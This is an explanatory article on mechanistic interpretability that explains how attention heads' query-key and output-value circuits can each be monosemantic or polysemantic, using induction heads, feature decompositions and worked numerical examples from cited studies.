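# Query-key and output-value polysemanticity in attention heads

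## How an attention head chooses where to read and what to write

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all of today's large language models. Heads carry information from one place in a text to another, and a large model contains thousands of them. At every word, one set of weights in each head determines which earlier words the head reads, and another determines what it writes at the current word as a result. Researchers call the first set the query-key side (QK) and the second the output-value side (OV).

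A component is *polysemantic* if it serves several unrelated purposes and *monosemantic* if it serves only one. An attention head has a query-key side, which chooses where to read, and an output-value side, which determines what to write. Either side can be polysemantic while the other is monosemantic, although researchers usually apply these terms to the head as a whole.

### Tokens and the residual stream

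A language model reads tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

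The model replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that alternate between two kinds. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a block of simple units called neurons) works on each token position separately. An attention layer consists of many heads side by side, and only in these layers can one position affect another. Both kinds add their output to the vector at each position instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position.

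This additive structure lets us study heads one at a time. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. They described an attention layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into one block per head and showed that the layer's output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each head. The heads within a layer run in parallel, without using one another's results.

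### Queries, keys and values

The token doing the attending is the destination, t, and a token it might read is a source, s. Their residual-stream vectors are x_t and x_s. A head has four learned matrices. W_Q turns x_t into a short vector called the query, W_K turns x_s into a key of the same length, and W_V turns x_s into a value. The dot product of the query and key is the attention score, which measures how well they match. The head computes a score for every source up to and including the destination, while a mask rules out later tokens because the model is trained to predict them. A softmax over the sources converts the scores into weights that sum to one, called the attention pattern. The head then adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, and the fourth matrix, W_O, expands the total to the full width of the residual stream.

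Before the softmax, the head divides each score by the square root of d_head, the number of entries in each query and key vector. Vaswani and colleagues explained that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head, so without this division, vectors with more entries would produce larger scores. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients are tiny and learning stalls.

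Four matrices are more than the explanation needs. Writing out the dot product of query and key gives

(W_Q x_t)^T (W_K x_s) = x_t^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_s

so the score depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K. The other two matrices merge in the same way. The head multiplies each source first by W_V and later by W_O, with nothing but a weighted sum in between, so only W_OV = W_O W_V matters. A whole head then comes down to two lines:

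a(t,s) = softmax over s of ( x_t^T W_QK x_s / √d_head )

output at t = Σ_s a(t,s) W_OV x_s

Elhage and colleagues rewrote the computation this way to make it easier to understand. No one runs a model in this form, because multiplying the matrices out would waste a lot of computation. W_QK appears only in the first line and W_OV only in the second, so where a head reads and what it writes are separate functions with separate weights. They are combined only when a(t,s) multiplies W_OV x_s.

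"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to separate where a head reads from what it writes. The model runs once to record every attention pattern, then runs again with those patterns frozen. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring the rescaling that real models apply between layers, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens because the first run already determined where each head reads.

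This separation causes errors that are visible in very small models. Suppose a single head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". In each case the head reads "keep", and the content of what it writes depends only on "keep". The destination token, "in" or "at", affects only how strongly the head writes it. So the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind when they read the weights of such models.

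The first line is somewhat more complicated in real models. Many use rotary position embeddings, which make the query-key score depend on the positions of the two tokens as well as their content. Most also normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked on Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, they treat rotary embeddings and normalisation as adjustments to the formula, and say that its basic premise extends to all the common attention designs they know of.

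### How much room each side has

W_QK and W_OV each have as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions. Each is a product of two thin matrices, so any vector passing through it is reduced to d_head numbers along the way. Its rank, the number of independent directions on which it acts, is therefore at most d_head.

The original transformer had a residual stream of 512 dimensions and eight heads per layer, each with a head dimension of 64. Current models are wider, but their heads have not grown much. *Reviser* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, has a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions and 64 layers of 40 heads, or 2,560 heads in total, each with a head dimension of 128. Written out in full, one head's W_QK would have about 26 million entries, but its rank is at most 128, one fortieth of the stream's width. Elhage and colleagues say the head dimension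 is usually between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's width.

Heads in modern models are also less separate than the formula implies. In Qwen2.5-32B, the 40 heads of a layer share eight sets of keys and values, a more efficient design called grouped-query attention. According to *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), all models in the newer Qwen 3 family also use this design and keep the head dimension at 128. The 32B model in that family has 64 query heads per layer and eight sets of keys and values. Heads in a group share W_K and W_V, but each has its own W_Q and its own block of W_O, so they can still read different tokens and write different things.

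A rank of 128 is small compared with 5,120, but it is much larger than the rank of what a single neuron writes, which is one. Each side of a head therefore has room for many independent directions, and potentially for more than one job.

### Features, neurons and superposition

To describe what a head does, researchers need units of meaning smaller than a whole residual-stream vector. The usual unit is the feature, a direction in the model's internal vectors that represents an identifiable property of the text, such as "this token is a first name" or "this line is LaTeX". On this view, a vector is the sum of the feature directions present, each scaled by how strongly it is active. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and they treat the claim that features are directions as a well-supported hypothesis.

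Some neurons in MLP layers stand for a single feature, especially in the early layers of image models. In large language models such neurons seem to be rare, and most neurons respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers first used the word "polysemantic" to describe this behavior in neurons, and later extended it to attention heads.

Superposition is the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more that are *nearly* at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, but with some interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then active at once to interfere. In one demonstration, a tiny network had to compress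 five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were sparse, it began to store additional ones, with interference that a nonlinear step at the output could partly filter out. A purely linear network never stored the additional features. These are toy results, and the paper reporting them says it is very unclear how far they generalise. But there is certainly pressure for space in real models. By the middle of a 50-layer transformer of the usual proportions, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one.

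If features overlap in this way, researchers can't find them by looking at a vector's coordinates one by one. The standard tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on a model's activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them, plus a constant and an error term. Kamath and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and took the dictionary directions as features. Any account of a head in terms of SAE features leaves out the information in the error term.

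Researchers can use features to see what information is present, but they need ablation to test whether the model depends on a particular component that carries it. They remove the component's activity, or replace it with something uninformative, and measure what gets worse. They can also ablate one side of a head by blocking an attention pattern while leaving the rest of the head alone. A weak effect does not prove that a component was idle, because other heads may compensate. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Kamath and colleagues had to alter more than twice as many heads to get the same effect when the other heads' attention could change as when they froze it.

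### The induction head

The induction head is the best-understood head in the literature, which makes it a good running example. Elhage and colleagues found and named it in two-layer models. Given a sequence of the form A B … A, it raises the probability that B comes next. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the second "cat" is the destination, and the head predicts "sat".

The induction head depends on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at the first "sat" then records both that this token is "sat" and that the token before it was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head forms a query from the current token's identity. The key at "sat" carries the identity of the preceding token, also "cat", so W_QK gives the match a high score and the head attends to "sat".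 W_OV then takes the identity of the attended token, "sat", and turns it into a direction that raises the logit of "sat". W_QK and W_OV therefore use different facts about the same source token. The dependence on an earlier head also explains why induction heads appeared in two-layer models and not in one-layer models.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes each side in terms of features. The head attends when "current token is X" at the destination matches "token after X" at the source. It then maps "current token is Y" at the source to "say Y" at the destination. Although X and Y can be any tokens, one sentence covers every case on each side.

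Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by a behavioural test that has the same two halves. They show the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time ("prefix matching"), and its output must increase the logit of whichever token it attends to ("copying"). The test is demanding because knowing which words usually follow which doesn't help with random tokens. When the current token has not appeared before, the attention weights still have to sum to one, and the induction heads in the two-layer models put theirs on the first token of the text and wrote next to nothing. High attention alone is therefore weak evidence that a head is moving information.

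Ablations suggest that the matching half of induction heads is important for in-context learning. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that removing 1% of a model's induction heads substantially hurt its ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Blocking only the induction pattern in these heads did about as much damage as removing them.

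Later work describes related heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish token-level induction heads, which copy verbatim, from concept-level ones, which copy whole words or their meanings. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Luger and colleagues report heads that match even more loosely, including one that matches on rhyme. The literal induction head is the simplest of these, since it attends for one reason and writes one kind of content.

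The formulas also allow either side of a head to have more than one purpose. W_QK could give high scores both to induction matches and to a quite different pairing of tokens, all within the same 128 directions. W_OV could copy the identity of some tokens and write something unrelated for others. What happens when a side has more than one purpose, and does mixing on one side lead to mixing on the other?

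## What counts as several reasons or several kinds of content

An attention score is a single number, so it doesn't show why a head attended to a token. A plot of the attention pattern shows only where the head reads. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) nevertheless describes the query-key side as already legible because anyone can make such a plot, and treats the output-value side as the opaque half. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the dot product of query and key hides how the two tokens interact. Researchers have to break the score into parts to tell whether a head attended for one reason or several.

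### Expanding the attention score

Written out, a sparse autoencoder's sum for a residual-stream vector x is

x = Σ_i f_i(x) d_i + b + e(x)

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is how active that feature is, b is a constant and e(x) is the error. Substituting this for both tokens and multiplying out gives

x_t^T W_QK x_s = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(x_t) f_j(x_s) (d_i^T W_QK d_j) + terms containing b or e

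Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, i at the destination and j at the source. It multiplies their activations by a weight, d_i^T W_QK d_j, that is the same for every text. The pair raises the score if this weight is positive and lowers it if negative. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses this expansion but leaves out the error, while Kamath and colleagues keep the constant and error terms so that the parts add up to the whole score.

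The pair weight is the dot product of W_Q d_i and W_K d_j. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret these two vectors as different roles a feature can play. At a destination token the feature changes the query, and at a source token it changes the key, which makes later tokens attend to the source token more or less.

A reason for attending is a property of a query-key pair, so a list of the features that activate only a head's queries, or only its keys, would not be enough to identify it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small four-layer language model into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One query piece responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it usually affects the model's output only when "it", "there"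 or "here" comes before the verb, because the key pieces that it matches respond to those words. In "he was excited", the query piece is active but makes little difference.

A *family* is a set of feature pairs that fit one description, such as "the current token matches the token before the source". A head is *QK-polysemantic* if it has two or more unrelated families, each of which can draw attention in contexts where the others contribute little or nothing. It is *QK-monosemantic* if a single family accounts for its attention wherever it attends and writes something. This excludes attention that a head places on the first token of a text without writing anything.

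Whether a family can draw attention depends on the other tokens present. Softmax weights depend on differences between scores, so a source whose score is 3 higher than another's (after the division by √d_head) receives about 20 times as much weight. The same match may therefore receive most of the attention in one text and little in another that contains a higher-scoring match. Luger and colleagues note that a head could attend to A if A is present and to B otherwise, just by giving A's keys higher scores. Such a head has two families that can each draw attention without the other, and it counts as QK-polysemantic only if A and B are unrelated.

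### Expanding the output

The same substitution works for what the head writes:

output at t = Σ_s a(t,s) ( Σ_j f_j(x_s) W_OV d_j + terms containing b or e )

If u_m is the direction along which a later component reads output feature m, then source feature j contributes

a(t,s) f_j(x_s) (u_m^T W_OV d_j)

to it. The units are now mappings from a source feature to an output feature. A head is *OV-polysemantic* if it has two or more unrelated families of mappings, each of which accounts for what the head writes in contexts where the others contribute little or nothing.

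Contributions to the output add, because the output, unlike the score, does not go through a softmax. If the attended token has several features that W_OV responds to, the head writes all of their outputs at once. In the linking-verb example, Bushnaq and colleagues think the associated value pieces carry information about both grammar and content. A head that always writes the two together writes one compound output, whereas OV-polysemanticity requires the head to write unrelated things on different occasions.

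The features that matter in the query-key expansion need not matter in the output-value expansion. Friedman and colleagues give the example of an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. Position determines where the head attends, and the word's meaning determines what the head writes. When they search for rules, they assume for simplicity that the two sets of features are the same, and they list this as a limitation.

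Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic, phrase the two sides as questions about where information moves to and from, and what information moves. Since each side can be monosemantic or polysemantic, there are four combinations:

| | Writes one kind of content | Writes several kinds of content |
|---|---|---|
| **Attends for one reason** | The literal induction head, which finds what followed the current token last time and copies it | Hypothetical: a head that always reads the previous token, and writes the gender of some nouns and the programming language of some keywords |
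| **Attends for several reasons** | Hypothetical: a head that reads either a repeated name or the last open bracket, and copies whichever it reads | The line-width head of Luger and colleagues |

The line-width head is an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku with three distinct behaviours. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends between the fragments of long words, and from one line break to an earlier one, which helps the model work out how long the current line is. None of these matches depends on the others. For example, when the head attends from "776" to "1", neither token contains a line break that could contribute to the score.

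The top right cell is hypothetical, but Bushnaq and colleagues found something that resembles part of it. Their model completes "The princess lost" with "her", using attention in its last layer to carry the femaleness of "princess" forward by one token. The query and key pieces responsible are important on almost every token, so this is ordinary previous-token attention that carries gender in this case. If a head copied everything about the previous token, one description would cover its output, but it would be OV-polysemantic if it copied only a few unrelated properties.

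### High rank is not polysemanticity

A head's rank is easy to compute, but it is not a reliable count of the head's jobs. A literal induction head follows a single rule, yet it needs many independent directions on both the query-key and output-value sides to keep thousands of tokens distinct as it matches and copies them.

Luger and colleagues observe that methods allowing only one output direction per unit split behaviours such as copying, or counting from one item to its successor, into many learned features, when each might make more sense as a single behaviour. They suspect that some single behaviours need a rank close to the full head dimension.

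Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural division between narrow and broad attention behaviours. They trained a multi-token transcoder, which replaces an attention layer, with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Each feature could write in only one direction, and moved information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. They then grouped features with similar mixtures. Features in the same group attend in the same way and differ only in what they move, so the size of a group roughly measures how many output directions the behaviour needs. The sizes followed a smooth power law however many groups they asked for. They did not split into many small groups and a few large ones, as would be expected if attention consisted of narrow associations (such as "keep … in mind") and wholesale copying. A second method that covered two layers gave similar results. If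 there is no gap between low-rank and high-rank behaviours, no cut-off in rank can separate heads with one job from heads with several.

Low rank doesn't guarantee a single purpose either. Even when W_QK has rank one, the lowest nonzero rank, a head can have two unrelated reasons to attend. In that case W_QK equals u v^T for two vectors u and v, and the score is (u·x_t)(v·x_s). Let destination feature A have a positive dot product with u, and source feature B a positive one with v. Let destination feature C and source feature D, which are unrelated to A and B, have negative dot products with u and v respectively. A with B raises the score, and so does C with D, because the product of two negatives is positive. A with D and C with B lower it.

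### Cues that add up are not alternative reasons

Several feature pairs usually contribute to an attention score at once. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". A "Mary" feature at the destination interacted with a "token after 'Mary'" feature at the source. A "name of aunt or uncle" feature also interacted with itself across the two positions. The cross terms between these interactions were weak, so the table of contributions has a rank of at least 2. The constant on the query side also interacted with general name features, which raised the heads' scores for names regardless of the destination token.

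These three interactions all raise the score of "Sue" and help to find the name that should come next. Under the definition above, they are evidence for one reason for attending, because they contribute to the same decision and a single description relates them. Counting independent interactions would give three reasons.

Lee and colleagues tested a similar case by intervention. They gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct prompts describing nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box contained, say, the jam. The model can find the answer from the order in which the object-box pairs appeared, or from the word "jam" itself. The researchers located a subspace for each cue in several heads. They then swapped the parts of the correct box's key and another box's key that lay in one subspace or in both. Swapping either cue alone moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most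 of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size did almost nothing.

The order cue usually occupied two or three dimensions, and the word cue nine or ten. Their sum is not a useful count of reasons, because in an ordinary prompt both cues point to the same box and serve the same lookup. The experiment does show that each cue has some influence when the two disagree. If either cue were enough to determine the lookup by itself, the only argument for calling them a single reason would be that they are related. To be a clear case of alternative reasons, the heads would have to respond to each cue in texts where the other has no role, as the line-width head does with years and line breaks.

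### Polysemanticity without superposition

In neurons, polysemanticity and superposition occur together. A neuron's output is its activation multiplied by one fixed vector. If a neuron is active for both Hebrew text and legal citations, later layers receive the same vector in either case, perhaps at a different strength. Other neurons are needed to distinguish the two cases, and spreading information over several neurons in this way is superposition.

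Luger and colleagues point out that a head, unlike a neuron, can use W_OV to send feature A in one direction and feature B in another, with up to d_head independent directions available. A later component can read either feature without needing the output of other heads. A head can therefore do several unrelated things without superposition, or it can share them with other heads, as polysemantic neurons do. They have not determined which the line-width head does.

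The attention score is a single number, so if two families raise it by the same amount, the attention weight doesn't show which one was responsible. This may not matter if the head just copies what it reads, because the copied content is right in both cases.

Families can also interfere within the query-key side. Lee and colleagues trained single heads to find an item by matching two hidden variables, each with several dimensions. When the head dimension was large enough for both variables, the head kept them separate. When it was too small, the head compressed them, and parts of one variable interacted with parts of the other. Lee and colleagues think the softmax probably makes this tolerable, because the best match still gets most of the attention weight. They leave open how often this interference occurs in real models. Several reasons for attending don't by themselves imply superposition,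 since a toy head with enough dimensions can keep independent matches separate.

### One rule or a list

The definitions are easy to apply to a head that reads years and line breaks, but harder to apply to some heads that Kamath and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model to say yes or no to claims about a banana's colour, and it answered "Yes" to yellow and "No" to red. Certain heads compared the "banana" token directly with the colour token. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

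The *concordance heads* attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour suited a banana, and the *discordance heads* attended when it didn't. Yellow features at the destination and banana features at the source raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores. Red features did the opposite. The concordance heads wrote features for a plausible property, and the discordance heads wrote features for a discordant statement.

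To check this account, the researchers strengthened a red feature and weakened a yellow one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of just one head could also reverse the answer.

The same heads also respond to arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, and "No" if 6 replaces 5. A feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 was active at "23". Its interaction with the "5" feature raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while its interaction with the "6" feature did the opposite. Again, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model had computed the sum first.

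Someone who had seen only these examples might conclude that the heads have two reasons to attend, because the colour of fruit has little to do with addition. Alternatively, a concordance head could have a single reason to attend, which is that a property at the destination fits the source.

Two observations favour the single rule. For features in general, interactions through W_QK tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. The eigenvalues of W_QK, which can be computed without choosing any features, show the same tendency. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. If v is an eigenvector of W_QK with a real eigenvalue λ, then v^T W_QK v = λ|v|², so when both tokens contain v, their match raises the score if λ is positive and lowers it if λ is negative. Mostly positive eigenvalues therefore suggest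 that a head generally attends more to tokens that share something with the current token, and mostly negative ones suggest that it attends less to them.

If W_QK stored an arbitrary list of memorised associations, with every query direction at right angles to every key direction, all its eigenvalues would be zero, however strong the associations were. The observed tendency therefore means that the query and key sides use overlapping directions, with the same sign more often than not.

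This is fairly good evidence that each of these heads follows one rule, but the pattern is only a tendency, and Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary. They don't know how many kinds of property the heads can check, or exactly what the output-value side uses from the source. Some eigenvalues may belong to other behaviours. Two kinds of question are also a small sample for inferring a general rule, although they differ enough to make a coincidence less likely.

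### The objection that "unrelated" depends on the describer

Both definitions rely on the word "unrelated". One objection is that whether a head is polysemantic would then depend on who described it. A broad enough description can unite any behaviours. For example, someone could say that the line-width head "finds earlier text that belongs with the current token". Someone could also split literal induction into a separate rule for each word in the vocabulary, such as "cat" or "dog".

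Choosing features does not remove the problem. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a person to define each feature by deciding which examples should match. In their toy task, they defined two variables, but a head with enough room split each one into its independent coordinates, units smaller than the variables they had defined.

The best reply is that a description makes predictions that can be tested. Luger and colleagues suggest that people or a grading model could check a precise text description of a head against every example in a dataset and notice the exceptions. "Finds text that belongs together" does badly on this test because it gives little idea which of the many related tokens the head will attend to. The narrower descriptions can also fail. The years behaviour seemed to apply to every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers changed the year in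 a fixed prompt, they found strong attention only up to 1986.

Friedman and colleagues made this kind of test quantitative. They trained SAEs on the output of each head in GPT-2 small and described each output feature with a list of rules, such as "the current token is 'then' and 'If' appeared earlier". The list predicted that the feature would be active if any of its rules applied. For each feature, they took 100 text openings that strongly activated it and 100 that did not activate it, and kept half of them for evaluation. Precision was the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall was the share of real activations that the rules predicted. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, though features in later layers needed more rules and still fitted less well.

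These tests also reveal exceptions. One feature appeared to respond to web addresses, through a rule linking "://" to "com", but "twitter" elsewhere in the text drew attention away and suppressed the feature. A person looking only at the strongest examples would probably have described the feature as "web addresses" and missed this exception.

A list of 100 accurate rules is not evidence of 100 reasons, because one short description may predict new cases just as well. If one does, it is reasonable to count one reason. If every short description fails and only the list works, the head probably has several. The count still depends partly on how one weighs brevity against accuracy. Luger and colleagues suspect that their answer-selection head is monosemantic, but they could not settle the question because they had no description precise enough to test.

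Some cases will still be borderline. The linking-verb query piece described by Bushnaq and colleagues interacts with two key pieces. One detects "it", and the other responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Their value pieces are mostly the same, though at least one seems to go only with the second detector. The description "a linking verb looks back to 'it', 'there' or 'here'" covers nearly everything, which is a good argument for counting one reason. But in "make it probable" the first detector responds to "it" and the second doesn't, so two descriptions predict slightly better than one, and a yes-or-no label loses this information.

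Researchers do not seem to have a standard measure of either form of polysemanticity. Luger and colleagues cluster activations and read examples, Friedman and colleagues count rules, and Jermyn and colleagues measure the sizes of groups. These measures are not interchangeable. A rule count rises when the feature dictionary is finer, and a group can be large because a head uses one rule to copy many tokens.

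## Why one side can be clean while the other is mixed

A head's query-key and output-value sides have different weights, so mixing on one side need not bring mixing on the other. To see this in the formula, write v_s for W_OV x_s, the vector that source s would contribute if it received all the attention. Then

output at t = Σ_s a(t,s) v_s

The destination vector x_t does not appear in v_s. A different destination token changes the attention weights a(t,s), and so the size of each source's contribution, but not its direction. The output is a weighted average of the v_s, so if one source receives nearly all the attention, the output is close to that source's v_s, regardless of which feature pair raised its score. Elhage and colleagues note that if two destination tokens attend equally to the same source, that source has the same effect on both.

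Replacing W_OV with another matrix would leave the head's own attention pattern unchanged, because W_OV does not enter the softmax. Replacing W_QK would leave every v_s unchanged. A W_QK with one family of matches can therefore occur with a W_OV that has several families of mappings, or the reverse. Finding out how often trained heads pair a particular reason for attending with a particular kind of content requires measurement.

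### The output does not record the reason

For a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues compare a head's effect to a function of the form

f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b) f_2(a,c)

where a is the source token, b the destination token and c a candidate for the next token. The query-key side supplies f_1 and the output-value side supplies f_2. Neither factor contains both b and c, which explains errors such as "keep … in bay". They thought the factored form was probably a good trade for the model overall, but they did not measure what the errors cost. They presumed that other effects in larger models would hide some of these errors, though not all.

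A head's output carries information from the source position but doesn't record which features matched to direct attention there. Later layers can sometimes infer the match from the output, if W_OV happens to copy the property that the key matched on. They may also be able to infer it from the features that formed the query, which are usually still present at the destination but may later be erased. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear information from the residual stream by writing its negative.

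The attention weights can themselves carry some information. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) examines a transformer that learned a multiplication task, in which the "=" token attends to the two operands. The query-key side controls only how much comes from each operand, yet in one head this amount seems to reflect the broad algebraic structure of the answer. When the sources have different contents, a later layer can detect such a signal from the proportions in which the head mixes them, but it has no direct access to the feature matches that set those proportions.

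### A worked example

Suppose a destination token can have the feature g ("ingredient") or j ("judge"). A source token can have m ("dish") or c ("court"), and also f ("French") or p ("plural"). Later layers read "French" along the direction u_f and "plural" along u_p. All these vectors are orthonormal, and every feature that is present has activation 1.

There are five source tokens, four of which have none of these features. A match scores 4 after the division by √d_head, and everything else scores 0. The matching source then receives

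e^4 / (e^4 + 4) = 54.6 / 58.6 ≈ 0.93

of the attention, and each of the others receives about 0.017. The table gives the outputs of three heads with different weights.

| W_QK / √d_head | W_OV | Attended token | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(g m^T + j c^T) | u_f f^T | "bouillabaisse", a French dish | 0.93 u_f |
| 4(g m^T + j c^T) | u_f f^T | "Cassation", a French court | 0.93 u_f |
| 4 g m^T | u_f f^T + u_p p^T | "bouillabaisse" | 0.93 u_f |
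| 4 g m^T | u_f f^T + u_p p^T | "tacos", a plural dish | 0.93 u_p |
| 4 g m^T | u_f f^T + u_p p^T | "crêpes", a French and plural dish | 0.93 u_f + 0.93 u_p |
| 4(g m^T + j c^T) | u_f f^T + u_p p^T | "tacos" | 0.93 u_p |
| 4(g m^T + j c^T) | u_f f^T + u_p p^T | "Assizes", a plural court name | 0.93 u_p |

The head with two reasons and one kind of content writes the same vector whether it attends from an ingredient to a French dish or from a judge to a French court. A later layer can distinguish the two cases only by whether the destination has g or j. Suppose the destination is "Rice", in a text where the word could be an ingredient or a judge's surname, so that g and j are both active. The residual stream then contains g + j + 0.93 u_f whether the text mentioned a French dish or a French court, and no later computation on that vector alone can recover which. If the text mentions both, each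 receives 0.49 of the attention, and the output rises only slightly, to 0.97 u_f.

The strength of the output doesn't reliably indicate a match either. If the destination has neither g nor j, all five scores are 0, so every source receives 0.2 of the attention and a French source still adds 0.2 u_f. A full match with a dish whose "French" feature has an activation of only 0.2 adds nearly the same amount, 0.19 u_f.

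The head that attends for one reason but writes two kinds of content doesn't cause this confusion. Only one possible match can produce a strong output. Because u_f and u_p are at right angles, a later layer can also read "French" and "plural" separately, even when "crêpes" makes the head write both. In real models the directions overlap somewhat. If the dot product of u_f and u_p were 0.3, "tacos" would register as 0.28 along the "French" direction.

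When both sides are mixed, a later layer can still recover the content from this head's output, but not whether "plural" came from a dish or a court. It could recover both if W_OV were u_m m^T + u_c c^T, where u_m and u_c are two more orthonormal directions. The output would then be 0.93 u_m for a dish and 0.93 u_c for a court, and even "Rice" would cause no ambiguity as long as only one of the two was present. This head would also be mixed on both sides, but its output would show which property W_QK matched, because W_OV copies the same properties that W_QK matches on.

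Orthonormal features do not guarantee clean heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) describes transformers trained on sequences generated by several independent hidden factors, which the models represented in orthogonal subspaces. Some heads specialised in one factor, while others contributed to several. The task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs for each factor, so the heads can divide that sum in many ways.

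### Different facts about the same token

In the example, the key depends on "dish" and the value depends on "French", much as the two sides of an induction head use different facts about one token. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from a large model, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla. When Chinchilla answered multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D, a group of "correct letter" heads attended from the last token of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and raised that letter's logit.

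Each letter comes before the text of its answer, so the causal mask prevents the letter's token from attending to that text. Information about which answer is right therefore has to reach the heads mostly through the query. Another group of heads seemed to collect this information from the text of the correct answer and move it to the last token.

To find out what the correct letter heads were matching, Lieberum and colleagues collected queries from the last token, and keys and values from the letters, in 1,024 prompts. They subtracted the averages from the queries and keys and compressed them from 128 dimensions to three. On ordinary questions, the compressed version produced attention that worked as well as the original. The keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and three dimensions are the fewest in which four points can all be equally far apart.

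They changed the labels to see what these dimensions represented. With random capital letters instead of A to D, the compressed attention still recovered a third to a half of the performance. This suggests the keys partly represent a general "Nth item in a list" feature and partly something specific to the usual letters. A three-dimensional version of the values, made from those of A to D, worked poorly with other labels, as one would expect if values carry the identity of the letter. At the token "B", then, the key represents roughly "second item" and the value represents "the letter B", and the heads write much the same thing whatever made B the right answer.

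One observation suggests that the two sides can also fail separately. Chinchilla did badly when the labels were the numbers 1 to 4. The values at the number tokens looked intact, but the correct letter heads barely attended to them. Lieberum and colleagues call this check anecdotal and their results on the meaning of the subspaces mixed. Their account predicts the heads' behaviour well only for ordinary labels.

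More recent work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar division with named features. Luger and colleagues describe a rhyme-matching induction head that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream". In this example, the main key feature is "newline after an 'ee' sound", which matches a feature for a similar sound at the destination. The main value feature is "current token is a newline", which the head maps to "say newline". The rhyme determines where the head attends, but the head mainly copies the line break.

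### Mixed in the weights, clean in use

A head's weights may encode a function that the head never performs in practice. For example, the head in the table that attends only to dishes can write either "French" or "plural", but every dish in the texts might be singular. W_OV would still map p to u_p, but each plural token elsewhere would receive only about 0.017 of the attention. The head would then write almost nothing except "French", even though its output-value weights are mixed.

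The same can happen on the query-key side. A head may strongly match judges with courts, but if W_OV writes nothing for any of the courts, the match only takes attention away from other tokens, which weakens their contributions to the output.

The earlier definitions of QK-polysemanticity and OV-polysemanticity depend on how a head is used, so a head can be monosemantic on one collection of texts and polysemantic on another that uses weights the first left idle. Someone who examines only the weights is likely to find more mixing than someone who observes the head as it processes text.

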